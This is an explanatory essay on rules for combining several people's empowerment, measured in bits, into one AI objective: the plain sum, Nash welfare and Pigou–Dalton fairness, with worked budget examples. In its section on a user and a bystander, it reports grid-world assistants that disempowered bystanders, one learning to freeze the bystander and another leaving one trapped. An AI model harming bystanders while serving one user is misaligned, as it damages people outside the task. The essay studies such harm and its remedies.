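# Prioritarian and concave aggregation of individual empowerment in AI objectives

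## How an AI would measure and combine people's power

Empowerment-based assistance means designing an AI system to increase what people are able to do, whatever they want. In most other work on assistance, the system infers a person's goal from their behavior and helps to bring it about. That inference can go wrong when people act clumsily, change their minds, or want something the designers left off the list of candidate goals. An AI that raises people's power can work without such a list, but it needs a measure of how much each person can bring about. If it serves more than one person, it also needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines everyone's amount into the single number the AI tries to raise. This rule determines who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone.

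In an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal may guess door B and open only that one, while a robot that raises the person's power opens both B and C. Opening the other two doors would not add to the person's power, because door A is too small for them and door D leads to the same place as C.

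The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* takes the same idea much further. It argues that almost any long-term goal calls for the same means, such as health, knowledge, wealth and influence, so an AI "simply needs to empower us" and could serve people well without a detailed model of their values.

### Empowerment in bits

The measure behind this work comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which argues that money in the bank gives a person more options, just as rank does for a chimpanzee and nearby sugar does for a bacterium. The paper draws on the board game Othello, where players with more available moves tend to do better. But counting actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

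They turned instead to channel capacity, a quantity from information theory. Engineers use it for the largest amount of information that a telephone line or a radio link can carry reliably. Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world as the line. A person's actions are the message that goes in, and what the person later perceives is the message that comes out. (Many later researchers take the resulting state of the world as the output instead.) Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

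E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action and S is the outcome. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference between them measures how much the action determines the outcome. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person could choose each available action.

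Suppose a person has four buttons, and each reliably opens a different door. If the person presses each button a quarter of the time, the uncertainty about which door will open is 2 bits. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, the outcome is certain whichever button the person presses, so empowerment is 0 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) derives that, in general, when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can reach.

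Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. Suppose each button opens its own door half of the time and the next door the other half, with the first door counting as next after the fourth. The person can still reach all four doors, but empowerment falls to 1 bit. By using only the first and third buttons, the person can reliably choose between one pair of doors and the other, and no other way of using the buttons conveys more information.

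A person's effective options are the alternatives among which they can reliably choose, and their number is 2 raised to the power of the person's bits. Zero bits give one option, and so no choice, while 2 bits give 4 options and 3 bits give 8. Each further bit doubles the number, so a gain of one bit takes one person from 2 options to 4 and another from 1,024 to 2,048. Much of the later disagreement about aggregation stems from this doubling.

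The figure also depends on how far ahead one looks. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compute it over a fixed number of steps, so a tool one step beyond that horizon adds nothing to a person's score. It also depends on whether unused options count. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, describe a hiker on a summit from which many trails lead down. The hiker's potential empowerment is high even while the hiker stands still, because it covers everything the hiker could do. Effective empowerment covers only the influence that the hiker's actual behaviour has on where the hiker ends up. The 2005 definition measures potential empowerment. Several assistance systems use effective empowerment because researchers can estimate it from observed behaviour.

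### Assistance for one person

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and an assistant can move the blocks. With the person in the centre and four blocks around them, an assistant that inferred the person's goal from a short list containing the true goal succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list and to 50% when every square was a candidate, often because the assistant had pushed a block onto the goal. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment succeeded every time without a list, but the person needed 4.8 steps. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduced a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger settings and applied it to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

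In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to programming assistants. They trained a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. The sample is small, but the study involved real users and a more realistic task than a grid world.

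More empowerment does not always mean more ability to get what one wants. A control panel that can set a wall to any of a thousand shades gives its user almost 10 bits of empowerment, and a panel that can open any one of four doors gives 2, but someone who cares only about the doors gains nothing from the first panel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a person who can attain many distinct goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that a person can have any amount of empowerment and still be unable to influence anything they care about.

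Designers can narrow the gap by choosing which variables count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to raise its own empowerment in the survival game Crafter, and counted only its influence over its inventory. Otherwise, learning to lower its own health would have raised its score. But choosing variables requires some of the judgement about what matters that the approach was meant to avoid.

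Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by measuring the goals a person could attain, on a scale where a free choice among k goals, each attainable with certainty, again equals log₂ k bits. Any measure of this sort, including empowerment, can be called individual power, and most questions about aggregation are the same for all of them.

### Why several people need a rule

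An assistant that serves one person can harm others without anyone intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. They then put a bystander into grid worlds where an assistant learned to raise a user's empowerment. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, which suggests that the objective is the right place to look for a remedy.

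The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment, multiplied by some weight, to the user's. Yang and colleagues mention this objective but do not study it. Even this simple sum is an aggregation rule, and someone has to choose the weight. Without any such rule, an AI can still recognise a plan that leaves everyone with at least as much power as before, but it cannot rank two plans when one gives Ben more power and the other gives Carla more. When resources are limited, most interesting choices are of this kind. Heitzig and Potham observe that earlier work on empowerment did not consider how to aggregate it across several people.

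They state conditions that a good rule should meet. One is anonymity, which means that only the amounts matter and not who has them, so 2 bits for Ben and 6 for Carla is exactly as good as 6 for Ben and 2 for Carla. In a weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's power, anonymity requires equal weights. Equal weights suit a public service better than a product, since a paying customer may well expect an assistant to take their side.

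Separability is the condition that people whom a choice does not affect have no bearing on it. If two plans differ only in what they do for Ben and Carla, and a third person has 3 bits under both, then the ranking of the plans must stay the same if that person has 30 bits instead. Anyone who thinks that the gaps between people matter in themselves will object, because the third person's position changes how Ben and Carla compare with everyone else. The condition makes the mathematics much simpler, however. Together with anonymity and some further assumptions, Heitzig and Potham show, it means that the rule must rank outcomes by a sum

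f(I₁) + f(I₂) + … + f(Iₙ)

in which I₁ is the first person's power in bits, I₂ the second person's, and so on, and f is one increasing function that applies to everybody. Choosing a rule of this type then comes down to choosing the shape of f. If f is a straight line, the rule is the plain sum of bits.

The Pigou–Dalton principle, from the economics of inequality, restricts that shape. It requires a rule to count a transfer from someone with more to someone with less as an improvement, provided that the transfer does not reverse their order. People can't hand power to each other like money, so "transfer" here means only that one person ends up with some number of bits fewer and the other with the same number more. Suppose Ben has 2 bits and Carla has 6, and an AI could bring them to 3 and 5. The total stays at 8, so the plain sum ranks the two situations equally and violates the principle.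 A summed rule satisfies the principle in this case if f(3) − f(2) is larger than f(6) − f(5). Concave rules, in which f is strictly concave and each further bit for the same person therefore counts for less, satisfy it in every case.

The principle is more demanding than it looks when power is measured in bits. In the example, Ben goes from 4 effective options to 8, while Carla goes from 64 to 32. The principle counts this as an improvement, although Carla loses eight times as many options as Ben gains. Someone who finds that hard to accept may be counting options, whereas Heitzig and Potham apply the principle to bits.

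### Two examples

Pigou–Dalton requires a rule to favor people with less power but doesn't specify how strongly, and concave rules differ greatly in this respect. Two invented cases illustrate the differences. Both assume that one bit of empowerment for one person is comparable with one bit for another, which is open to dispute.

In the exchange example, Ana has 1 bit of power and everyone else has 10 bits. In effective options, Ana has 2 and each of the others has 1,024. An AI can either give Ana one more bit or give one more bit to each of some number of the others. How many of the others must gain a bit before their gains together outweigh Ana's? For a summed rule, the number must exceed

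(f(2) − f(1)) / (f(11) − f(10))

that is, the value of Ana's second bit divided by the value of somebody else's eleventh. Pigou–Dalton guarantees that this ratio is greater than one. It sets no upper limit, and so it is compatible with a rule under which two people are enough and with a rule under which a million are too few.

An AI must spend resources to raise anyone's power, and the cost per bit, meaning what it must spend to give a person one more bit, can differ greatly between people. It may be low for someone who lacks only a key or a password, and very high for someone with a severe illness. In the budget example, everyone starts at 0 bits. One person costs 10,000 units per bit, and 1,000 other people cost 1 unit per bit each. For simplicity, these costs stay the same however many bits a person already has. One bit for the first person therefore costs as much as 10 bits for each of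 the other thousand, which would take each of them from one effective option to 1,024. How much of a fixed budget should go to the first person, and how much power should the others have before any of it does?

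## The plain sum of bits and why it favours people who are cheap to help

The simplest aggregation rule adds up everybody's bits. In the exchange example, it values Ana's second bit the same as somebody else's eleventh, so one more bit for each of two other people outweighs one more for Ana. In the budget example, it spends nothing on the costly person, however large the budget is. Few people will be comfortable with both results, but the rule has more in its favour than these examples suggest.

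### The case for adding up bits

A designer who adds up bits has no weights to choose. Most concave rules include a number that sets how fast the value of each further bit falls, and reasonable people will disagree about that number. The sum also treats people alike in that a bit counts the same whoever gets it.

Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of everyone's welfare, have long defended their sum in this way. Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) discusses two of them. The philosopher Richard Hare argued that giving equal weight to people's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi held that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people whose needs are equally urgent. On this view, a rule that counts Ana's bit for more than Ben's discriminates against Ben.

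Harsanyi also considered what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In a group of ten, each person's expected number of bits would be a tenth of the total, so someone who cared only about that number would choose the largest total. But a person might well prefer 4 bits for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 10, which would give them a reason to reject the sum. Sen finds it unclear what people would choose in such a position, and doubts that a prudent choice made there settles what is right in real life.

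Adding up bits also has a practical advantage. Suppose everyone's life divides into home and work, and nothing in one affects the other. Heitzig and Potham require a single person's power to equal their power at home plus their power at work. They can't require this of the aggregate for several people, because that would conflict with their other conditions, but the plain sum has this property anyway. One AI system could therefore manage homes and another workplaces, each raising its own total as far as it can, and together they would reach the largest overall total. Under a concave rule, the home system would need information about Ana's power at work to decide how much to help her. Anyone who wants to favour the least powerful will think the system should have that information.

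### Bits and the product of options

The sum of bits already includes a kind of diminishing returns. If N₁ is the first person's number of effective options, N₂ the second person's, and so on, then

log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ Nₙ = log₂ (N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ)

so raising total bits is the same as raising the product of everyone's options. (Economists call a product of individual amounts Nash welfare.) Ben's 2 bits and Carla's 6 give them 4 and 64 options. The product is 256, and its logarithm is 8 bits. As long as their choices don't interfere with each other, 256 is also the number of combinations that the two of them can bring about between them.

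A rule that added up options instead of bits would favour people who already have many options. One more bit would give Ana 2 further options and a person with 10 bits 1,024, so the rule would value the second gain 512 times as highly. It would also concentrate resources when everyone needs the same amount of help to gain a bit. Suppose ten people start with one option each, a bit takes 1 unit of resources, and the AI has 10 units. Using one unit on each person produces 20 options in total, while using all 10 on one person produces 1,033, including the one option each of the other nine still has. The sum of bits is indifferent between these plans, since both produce 10 bits. It is therefore much less prone to concentrating resources than a sum of options, though this doesn't settle which unit is better.

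### How the budget is spent

In the budget example, one unit buys a whole bit for any of the thousand people who are cheap to help, or a ten-thousandth of a bit for the person who is costly to help. Maximising the sum means spending each unit where it buys the most bits, and with constant costs that is always on one of the thousand. A budget of 10,000 units gives them 10,000 bits in total. A budget of 10 million, divided evenly among them, gives each 10,000 bits, or 2^10,000 effective options, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, while the person who is costly to help still has one option.

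This result holds however small the difference in cost. The costly person would get nothing even at 1.01 units per bit. If one of the thousand cost 0.99 units per bit, the whole budget would go to that person and the other 999 would get nothing. Even when the thousand all cost the same, maximising the sum doesn't require dividing the budget among them, because 10 bits each gives the same total as 10,000 bits for one person.

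Constant costs are a defensible simplification. Heitzig and Potham find it plausible that power grows in proportion to money if people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. Each independent yes-or-no choice adds one bit, so the cost per bit stays constant if every choice costs the same to arrange.

If each successive bit costs more than the last, maximising the sum can eventually help the costly person, which it never does when the cost per bit is constant. Suppose each further option costs 10,000 units for the costly person and 1 unit for anyone else, so that each successive bit costs twice as much as the one before. Maximising the sum then means spending nothing on the costly person until each of the thousand has about 10,000 options, or 13.3 bits, which takes almost 10 million units.

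Communications engineers face the same problem when a transmitter must divide limited power among several users whose data rates are measured in bits. *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel* shows that, when power is low, the largest possible total rate depends only on the noise at the user with the clearest reception. The transmitter reaches that total by giving this user all its power. If one of two users has ten times as much noise as the other, the paper's formula implies that dividing the power roughly equally achieves 55% of the largest total. Engineers often consider a more even division worth the loss in total rate. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) lists the largest total as one of several possible objectives and notes that efficiency and fairness typically conflict.

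Concentrating an AI's help on a few people also raises a political concern. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, adopt the Pigou–Dalton principle because they do not want an AI to "concentrate power in the hands of a few". The plain sum has no such safeguard and ranks a world where one person has 1,001 bits and 99 people have none above a world where all hundred have 10 bits each.

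### Sen's objection to the utilitarian sum

Sen's lecture contains the best-known version of this complaint. He imagined dividing a fixed amount of income between two people. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any income as the other, whom Sen called a "pleasure-wizard". To maximize total utility, a utilitarian gives the pleasure-wizard more of the income. The disabled person is then worse off twice over, because they receive less income and get less utility from the same amount.

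Suppose the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of income and the disabled person's is half of that. If they share an income of 100, total utility is highest when the pleasure-wizard gets 80 and the disabled person gets 20. This utilitarian division gives the pleasure-wizard four times as much utility as the disabled person, whereas an equal division would give the pleasure-wizard twice as much. The disabled person still gets something because the pleasure-wizard gains less and less from further income. In the budget example, the gains of the people who are cheap to help don't diminish in this way, so the person who is costly to help gets nothing.

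Sen did not claim that disabled people always gain less from extra income. When they gain more, the utilitarian sum gives them more. The same is true of power. Many people with very little power would gain a lot from each unit of resources, so the plain sum gives them high priority. It works badly for people who have little power and would also gain little from each unit.

A defender of the sum could reply by changing the scale so that a disabled person's extra income counts as a larger gain in utility. Sen grants that this is always possible, but the numbers then measure how much the designer thinks each gain matters rather than how much anyone gains. Rescaling is even less attractive with bits, because a designer who counts one bit as two for a person who is harder to help has brought back the weights that the plain sum was supposed to make unnecessary.

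Sen also didn't need to assume that the worse-off person should always take priority. Anyone who gives some weight to how badly off people are, and some to how much they would gain, already rejects the plain sum. They can do so without settling how much extra the person who is harder to help should get, or agreeing to give that person 10 million units.

### An assistant with a user and a bystander

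Experiments on sums of empowerment are scarce, and the most relevant involve only two simulated people. Yang and colleagues built five-by-five grid worlds containing a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. Each person walks toward a goal square, and a new goal appears elsewhere when they reach it. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. Its training doesn't include the bystander's empowerment, which amounts to giving the bystander a weight of zero in a weighted sum.

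The experiment used 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and assistants trained with two different objectives. Each person's empowerment was measured by how much their actions influenced where they would be three steps later. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Objective: raise the user's empowerment | Objective: infer the user's goal and help with it |
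|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More ability did not always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had little reason to interfere. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there, since the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The bystander would have been very easy to help, and even a small positive weight on the bystander might have been enough to make the assistant move the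 box.

These percentages apply less well to offices or hospitals than to the grids, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to start the user in a spot that boxes could close off, and any loss, however small, counts as disempowerment.

Yang and colleagues then tried the plain sum, with equal weights for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They credit this objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but the "joint empowerment" in that paper is a different quantity, the capacity of a single channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state of the world. The difference shows in the example of a staircase lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs. If two people flip their switches at random without telling each other, neither can control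 whether the lamp ends up on, so each has 0 bits of influence and the sum is 0. Together they could set the lamp as they liked, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. Van der Heiden and colleagues used joint empowerment to make teams of artificial agents coordinate better on a shared task, where fairness between the members was not at issue.

A closer precedent comes from computer games. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had a computer-controlled companion maximise a true weighted sum. The weights were 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own, and 0.3 for the companion's influence on what the player perceives. They found these weights by experiment, aiming to make the character behave like a good companion, so the weights can't be used to decide how much one person should count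 against another.

Yang and colleagues tested the equal-weight sum on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals than before, and the bystander significantly more. Some loss to the user is expected when an assistant no longer works for the user alone, and the researchers leave open whether the exchange is worth it.

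The trial shows that giving the bystander a weight can undo much of the harm, at least where the assistant can find a way to do so. It is weak evidence about the budget example, because with two people there is no crowd whose small gains could add up to outweigh one person's large one. The researchers did not vary how hard the bystander was to help or test a concave rule on the same layouts, so nobody knows whether such a rule would have chosen different moves. The 48% of layouts without a significant change would be a good place to test one. In some of them, helping the bystander may have reduced the user's empowerment by more than it raised the bystander's, and a rule that gives extra weight to the less powerful might have helped. In others, the assistant may have had no useful move to make, so a different rule would have changed nothing.

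## Nash welfare and the sum of logarithms

Nash welfare multiplies people's bits of empowerment together instead of adding them, which changes the result in both examples. Doubling one person's bits doubles the product, so going from 1 bit to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The measure is named after the mathematician John Nash, who arrived at the product by studying how two people bargain.

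### From bargaining to social welfare

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two rational people should each expect to gain from a deal. Numbers called utilities can represent a person's preferences, but the preferences fix neither the zero nor the unit. Nash set zero at what each person has if they reach no agreement. He left the unit free, so multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 must not change the answer.

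Nash then added three assumptions. The bargainers never settle for a deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally, which he took to express equal bargaining skill. And if they would choose a deal from a set, they would still choose it after some of the other deals became unavailable.

The only solution that meets these conditions is the deal with the largest product of gains. To prove this, Nash chose the units so that both people gain 1 from that deal. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because otherwise a lottery between the two deals could reach a product above the maximum of 1. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. The bargainers would choose gains of 1 and 1 from that larger set, and they would still choose them if the set were reduced to the possible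 deals.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book, a ball and a pen. The solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter.

Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, used the product to judge whole societies. They replaced the failed negotiation with an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and proved that only the product of people's gains over this origin satisfies their conditions. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the conditions to AI systems that learn by trial and error on behalf of several people.

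Their version has four conditions. Pareto optimality requires that a plan rank above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Anonymity again means that it does not matter who has which amount. Continuity requires that if a plan ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. The least familiar condition is that the ranking of two plans may depend only on the ratio, for each person, of what they get under one plan to what they get under the other.

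Anonymity and the ratio condition together almost imply that outcomes are ranked by the product of people's amounts. Suppose Ben has 1 unit of something and Carla has 3. By anonymity, it would be equally good if Ben had 3 and Carla had 1. That swap triples Ben's amount and cuts Carla's to a third. Because only ratios count, the same changes must be neutral from any other starting point, for instance from 5 and 60 to 15 and 20. The product is 300 both times, although the total falls from 65 to 35. Pareto optimality then implies that larger products are better. As long as nobody has zero, this argument doesn't use continuity.

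Anyone who rejects the product must therefore reject one of these conditions. The ratio condition is the obvious candidate because it treats a change from 1 bit to 2 as equivalent to a change from 100 bits to 200, which is not self-evident.

### Multiplying options or multiplying bits

An AI could multiply people's options or their bits. Multiplying options is the same as adding bits, so it has all the faults of the plain sum. Multiplying bits gives a different rule, which is equivalent to maximising

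log I₁ + log I₂ + … + log Iₙ

where I₁ is again the first person's power in bits. People may call either rule a "sum of logs", because bits are themselves logarithms of options. The difference shows when Ben and Carla go from 2 and 6 bits to 3 and 5. The product of their options stays at 256, while the product of their bits rises from 12 to 15. Only the product of bits satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle for bits, so it is the one that can serve as a correction to the plain sum.

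In the exchange example, raising Ana from one bit to two doubles the product of everyone's bits, while raising another person from 10 bits to 11 multiplies it by 1.1. Ana's gain therefore counts as much as about 7.3 of those gains (log 2 / log 1.1), so it takes at least eight such people gaining a bit each to outweigh her.

The priority for people with less power has a limit. Barman, Krishna and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* that the product does not rise when the worse-off person gains much less than the better-off person loses. If Ben has 2 bits and Carla has 6, the AI may take up to 2 bits from Carla to give Ben one. Taking exactly 2 bits leaves the product at 12, and taking more lowers it.

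The product of bits violates one of Heitzig and Potham's conditions, which is that the ranking of two situations must stay the same if a delay reduces everyone's ability to reach every goal by the same factor. On their measure, such a delay takes the same number of bits from each person. Suppose one plan gives Ben 12 bits and Carla 19, and another gives them 14 and 15. The first has the larger product, 228 against 210. If a delay takes 10 bits from each person under either plan, the products become 18 and 20, and the ranking reverses. A defender of the product can accept this, because 2 extra bits matter more to someone who has 2 than to someone who has 12.

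### Why everyone gets the same resources

In the budget example, everyone starts at 0 bits and the cost per bit is constant. Let r₁ be the resources that the AI spends on the first person and c₁ that person's cost per bit, so that the person ends up with r₁/c₁ bits. The product for all n people is

(r₁/c₁) × (r₂/c₂) × … × (rₙ/cₙ) = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) / (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)

The AI chooses the amounts in the numerator but cannot change the costs in the denominator, so it has to maximize the product of the r's while keeping their total within the budget. If it spends 4 units on one person and 6 on another, those two amounts multiply to 24. Moving one unit from the second person to the first raises this to 25. Evening out any two unequal amounts raises the product in the same way, so the best division gives everyone the same amount.

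The amount of resources each person needs per bit drops out because the product ranks allocations the same way whatever unit each person's power is measured in. Someone who needs twice the resources per bit gets half as many bits from any given amount, which changes the numbers just as measuring that person's power in a unit twice as large would.

Each of the 1,001 people in the budget example gets an equal share of the budget. With 10,000 units, that is about 9.99 units each. The thousand people who are easy to help get about 9.99 bits each, instead of the 10 they would get under the plain sum, and the person who is hard to help gets about a thousandth of a bit. With 10 million units, the thousand get about 9,990 bits each and the person who is hard to help gets just under one.

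If each successive bit takes more resources than the last, the person who needs the most resources per option may get more than an equal share. Suppose, as before, that each further option takes 10,000 units for this person and 1 unit for anyone else. With 10 million units in total, the product of everyone's bits is largest when this person gets about 44,000 units, more than four times an equal share. They then have 2.4 bits, and the others have about 13.3 bits each.

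The derivation also assumes that each unit of resources helps only one person. *Proportional Fair MU-MIMO in 802.11 WLANs* (2013) finds an exception in wireless networks, where equal shares of transmission time need not be best when one transmission can serve several users. Similarly, a ramp or a translated website may give many people more power at once.

### Unequal starting points

Few people have zero power before an AI helps them. If a person starts with s bits of power and each additional bit takes c units of resources, then r units bring them to s + r/c bits, which equals (s × c + r)/c. Maximizing the product of everyone's bits therefore divides the budget as if each person had already received s × c units, the amount the AI would have needed to give them their present power. The first unit of the budget goes to whoever has the lowest s × c.

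Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick (2023), in *Dividing Good and Better Items Among Agents with Bivalued Submodular Valuations*, use an equivalent test for dividing indivisible items. Their procedure compares people by the ratio of what each would have with one more item to what each has now.

Suppose everyone in the budget example starts with 1 bit instead of 0. The costly person then counts as having already received 10,000 units, and each of the others as having received 1. The AI spends nothing on the costly person until each of the others has 10,000 bits, which takes 9,999,000 units in total. If everyone had started with 0 bits, the costly person would have received an equal share from the beginning.

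The person with the least power may still get no help. Priority goes to whoever has the lowest value when their bits are multiplied by the units they need per additional bit. Someone who has half a bit and needs 10,000 units per bit has a value of 5,000. If the others each have 10 bits and need 1 unit per bit, their value is 10, so they come first until each of them has 5,000 bits. In the exchange example, Ana comes first only as long as she needs less than ten times as many units per bit as the others.

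The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as zero. Barman and colleagues add 1 to everyone's amount so that a single zero cannot reduce the product to zero. In the budget example, adding 1 bit to everyone's amount would have the same effect as starting everyone at 1 bit.

### The case for the product

Network engineers know the same rule as proportional fairness. A division of capacity is proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other possible division, users' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) attributes the criterion to Frank Kelly and places it in a family of rules that also includes raising the lowest rate as far as possible. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) showed that a network can settle at a proportionally fair division when senders raise their rates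 in small steps and cut them by a fraction.

Wi-Fi offers a real example of dividing a scarce resource equally. The resource is airtime, the time a device can use the channel, and a slow device needs more of it to receive the same data. *A control theoretic approach to achieve proportional fairness in 802.11e EDCA WLANs* (2015) reports that a proportionally fair division gives fast and slow devices the same share of airtime. Ordinary Wi-Fi tended to equalise the rates at which they received data instead, so one slow device could slow down all the others.

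In *Ending the Anomaly*, Høiland-Jørgensen, Kazior and colleagues (2017) built software that divides airtime equally and tested it with two fast devices and one slow one. They also changed how data is queued for sending, which contributed to the gains.

| | Ordinary Wi-Fi | Equal airtime |
|---|---|---|
| Slow device's share of airtime | 79% | 33% |
| Slow device's speed (Mbps) | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Fast devices' speeds (Mbps) | 7.1 and 6.3 | 38.8 and 35.6 |
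| Total speed (Mbps) | 18.7 | 76.4 |

The product of the three speeds rose almost twelvefold, and Linux developers accepted the software into the kernel, so it evidently works in practice. But the slow device lost more than half its speed. A user with an old laptop may tolerate that more easily than a disabled person would tolerate losing most of their power.

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximise a geometric average, the nth root of the product of n amounts. One of these is Kelly betting, a rule for deciding what fraction of one's money to stake. The resemblance gives little support to the product as a rule of fairness, because a gambler's wins can make up for the same gambler's losses, whereas fairness concerns gains and losses to different people.

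Another argument starts from the difficulty of finding a common unit for different people. With suitable units, the division that maximises the product also maximises both the total and the smallest amount. In the budget example, one can count a bit as 10,000 points for the person whose bits each take 10,000 units of resources, and as 1 point for anyone else. Each unit of resources then produces one point, so all ways of spending the budget have the same total, and an equal division makes the smallest amount as large as possible. This appeals to people who doubt that bits are comparable between people, but those who think they are comparable will ask why one person's bit should count as 10,000 of another's.

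Mandal and Gan give the most precise support. They proved that when each state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies their four conditions must rank plans by the product. Ranking plans by the lowest amount violates Pareto optimality and the ratio condition, and a weighted sum that gives larger weights to worse-off people violates the ratio condition.

They also proved that under the plan with the largest product, each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the plan that maximizes the lowest amount. If someone could get more than n times as much under the other plan, they would gain more than (n − 1) × 100% by switching. The other n − 1 people can lose at most 100% each, so the percentage changes would add up to more than zero, which proportional fairness rules out.

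The guarantee is useful for two or three people but weak for a large group. With 10 million units in the budget example, the AI could give everyone 909 bits. The costly person is guaranteed only 1/1,001 of that, or 0.91 bits, and maximizing the product gives them 0.999 bits. Mandal and Gan proved that no better general guarantee is possible.

An AI that multiplies amounts also has to decide how to treat chance. Suppose it can either toss a coin to decide whether Ben or Carla gets 1 unit and the other nothing, or give each of them slightly less than half a unit for certain. The toss gives each of them half a unit on average, so an AI that multiplies expected amounts, as Mandal and Gan do, would choose it. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies the amounts people actually receive and then averages over the possible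 results. The toss then scores zero, because someone always gets nothing. This order seems better for power, since the loser of the toss would have to live with the result, but it is harder to compute. Fan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best plan in every case, unless a widely held assumption of computer science is false.

They recommend the product partly because engineers do not have to adjust the relative scales of people's rewards. In their example, a delivery company trains an AI to complete as many deliveries as possible, and the AI neglects customers in places that are hard to serve. When the engineers increase the weight on those places, the AI neglects others. Maximising the product avoids this, because the product rises steeply when a neglected customer gets a little more.

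### Equal resources and unequal power

Equal resources can still leave someone with almost no power if they need far more resources than others for each bit of empowerment. In the budget example, each of the others has 10,000 times as many bits as this person, however large the budget is. In Sen's case of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard, maximizing the product of their utilities divides the income equally. This is a considerable improvement on the utilitarian division, but it still leaves the disabled person with less utility, because it doesn't compensate for a disability that reduces what they get from every unit of income.

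This result will appeal to someone who thinks that each person is entitled to an equal share of an AI's help. It also prevents one person whose power is hard to increase from taking most of the budget. But someone who wants the AI to secure a basic level of power for everyone will find it inadequate. Heitzig and Potham also favour an equal split in their example of dividing resources, but the two people in it turn resources into power equally well, so an equal split also gives them equal power. When people differ in this ability, an AI has to choose between equal resources and equal power.

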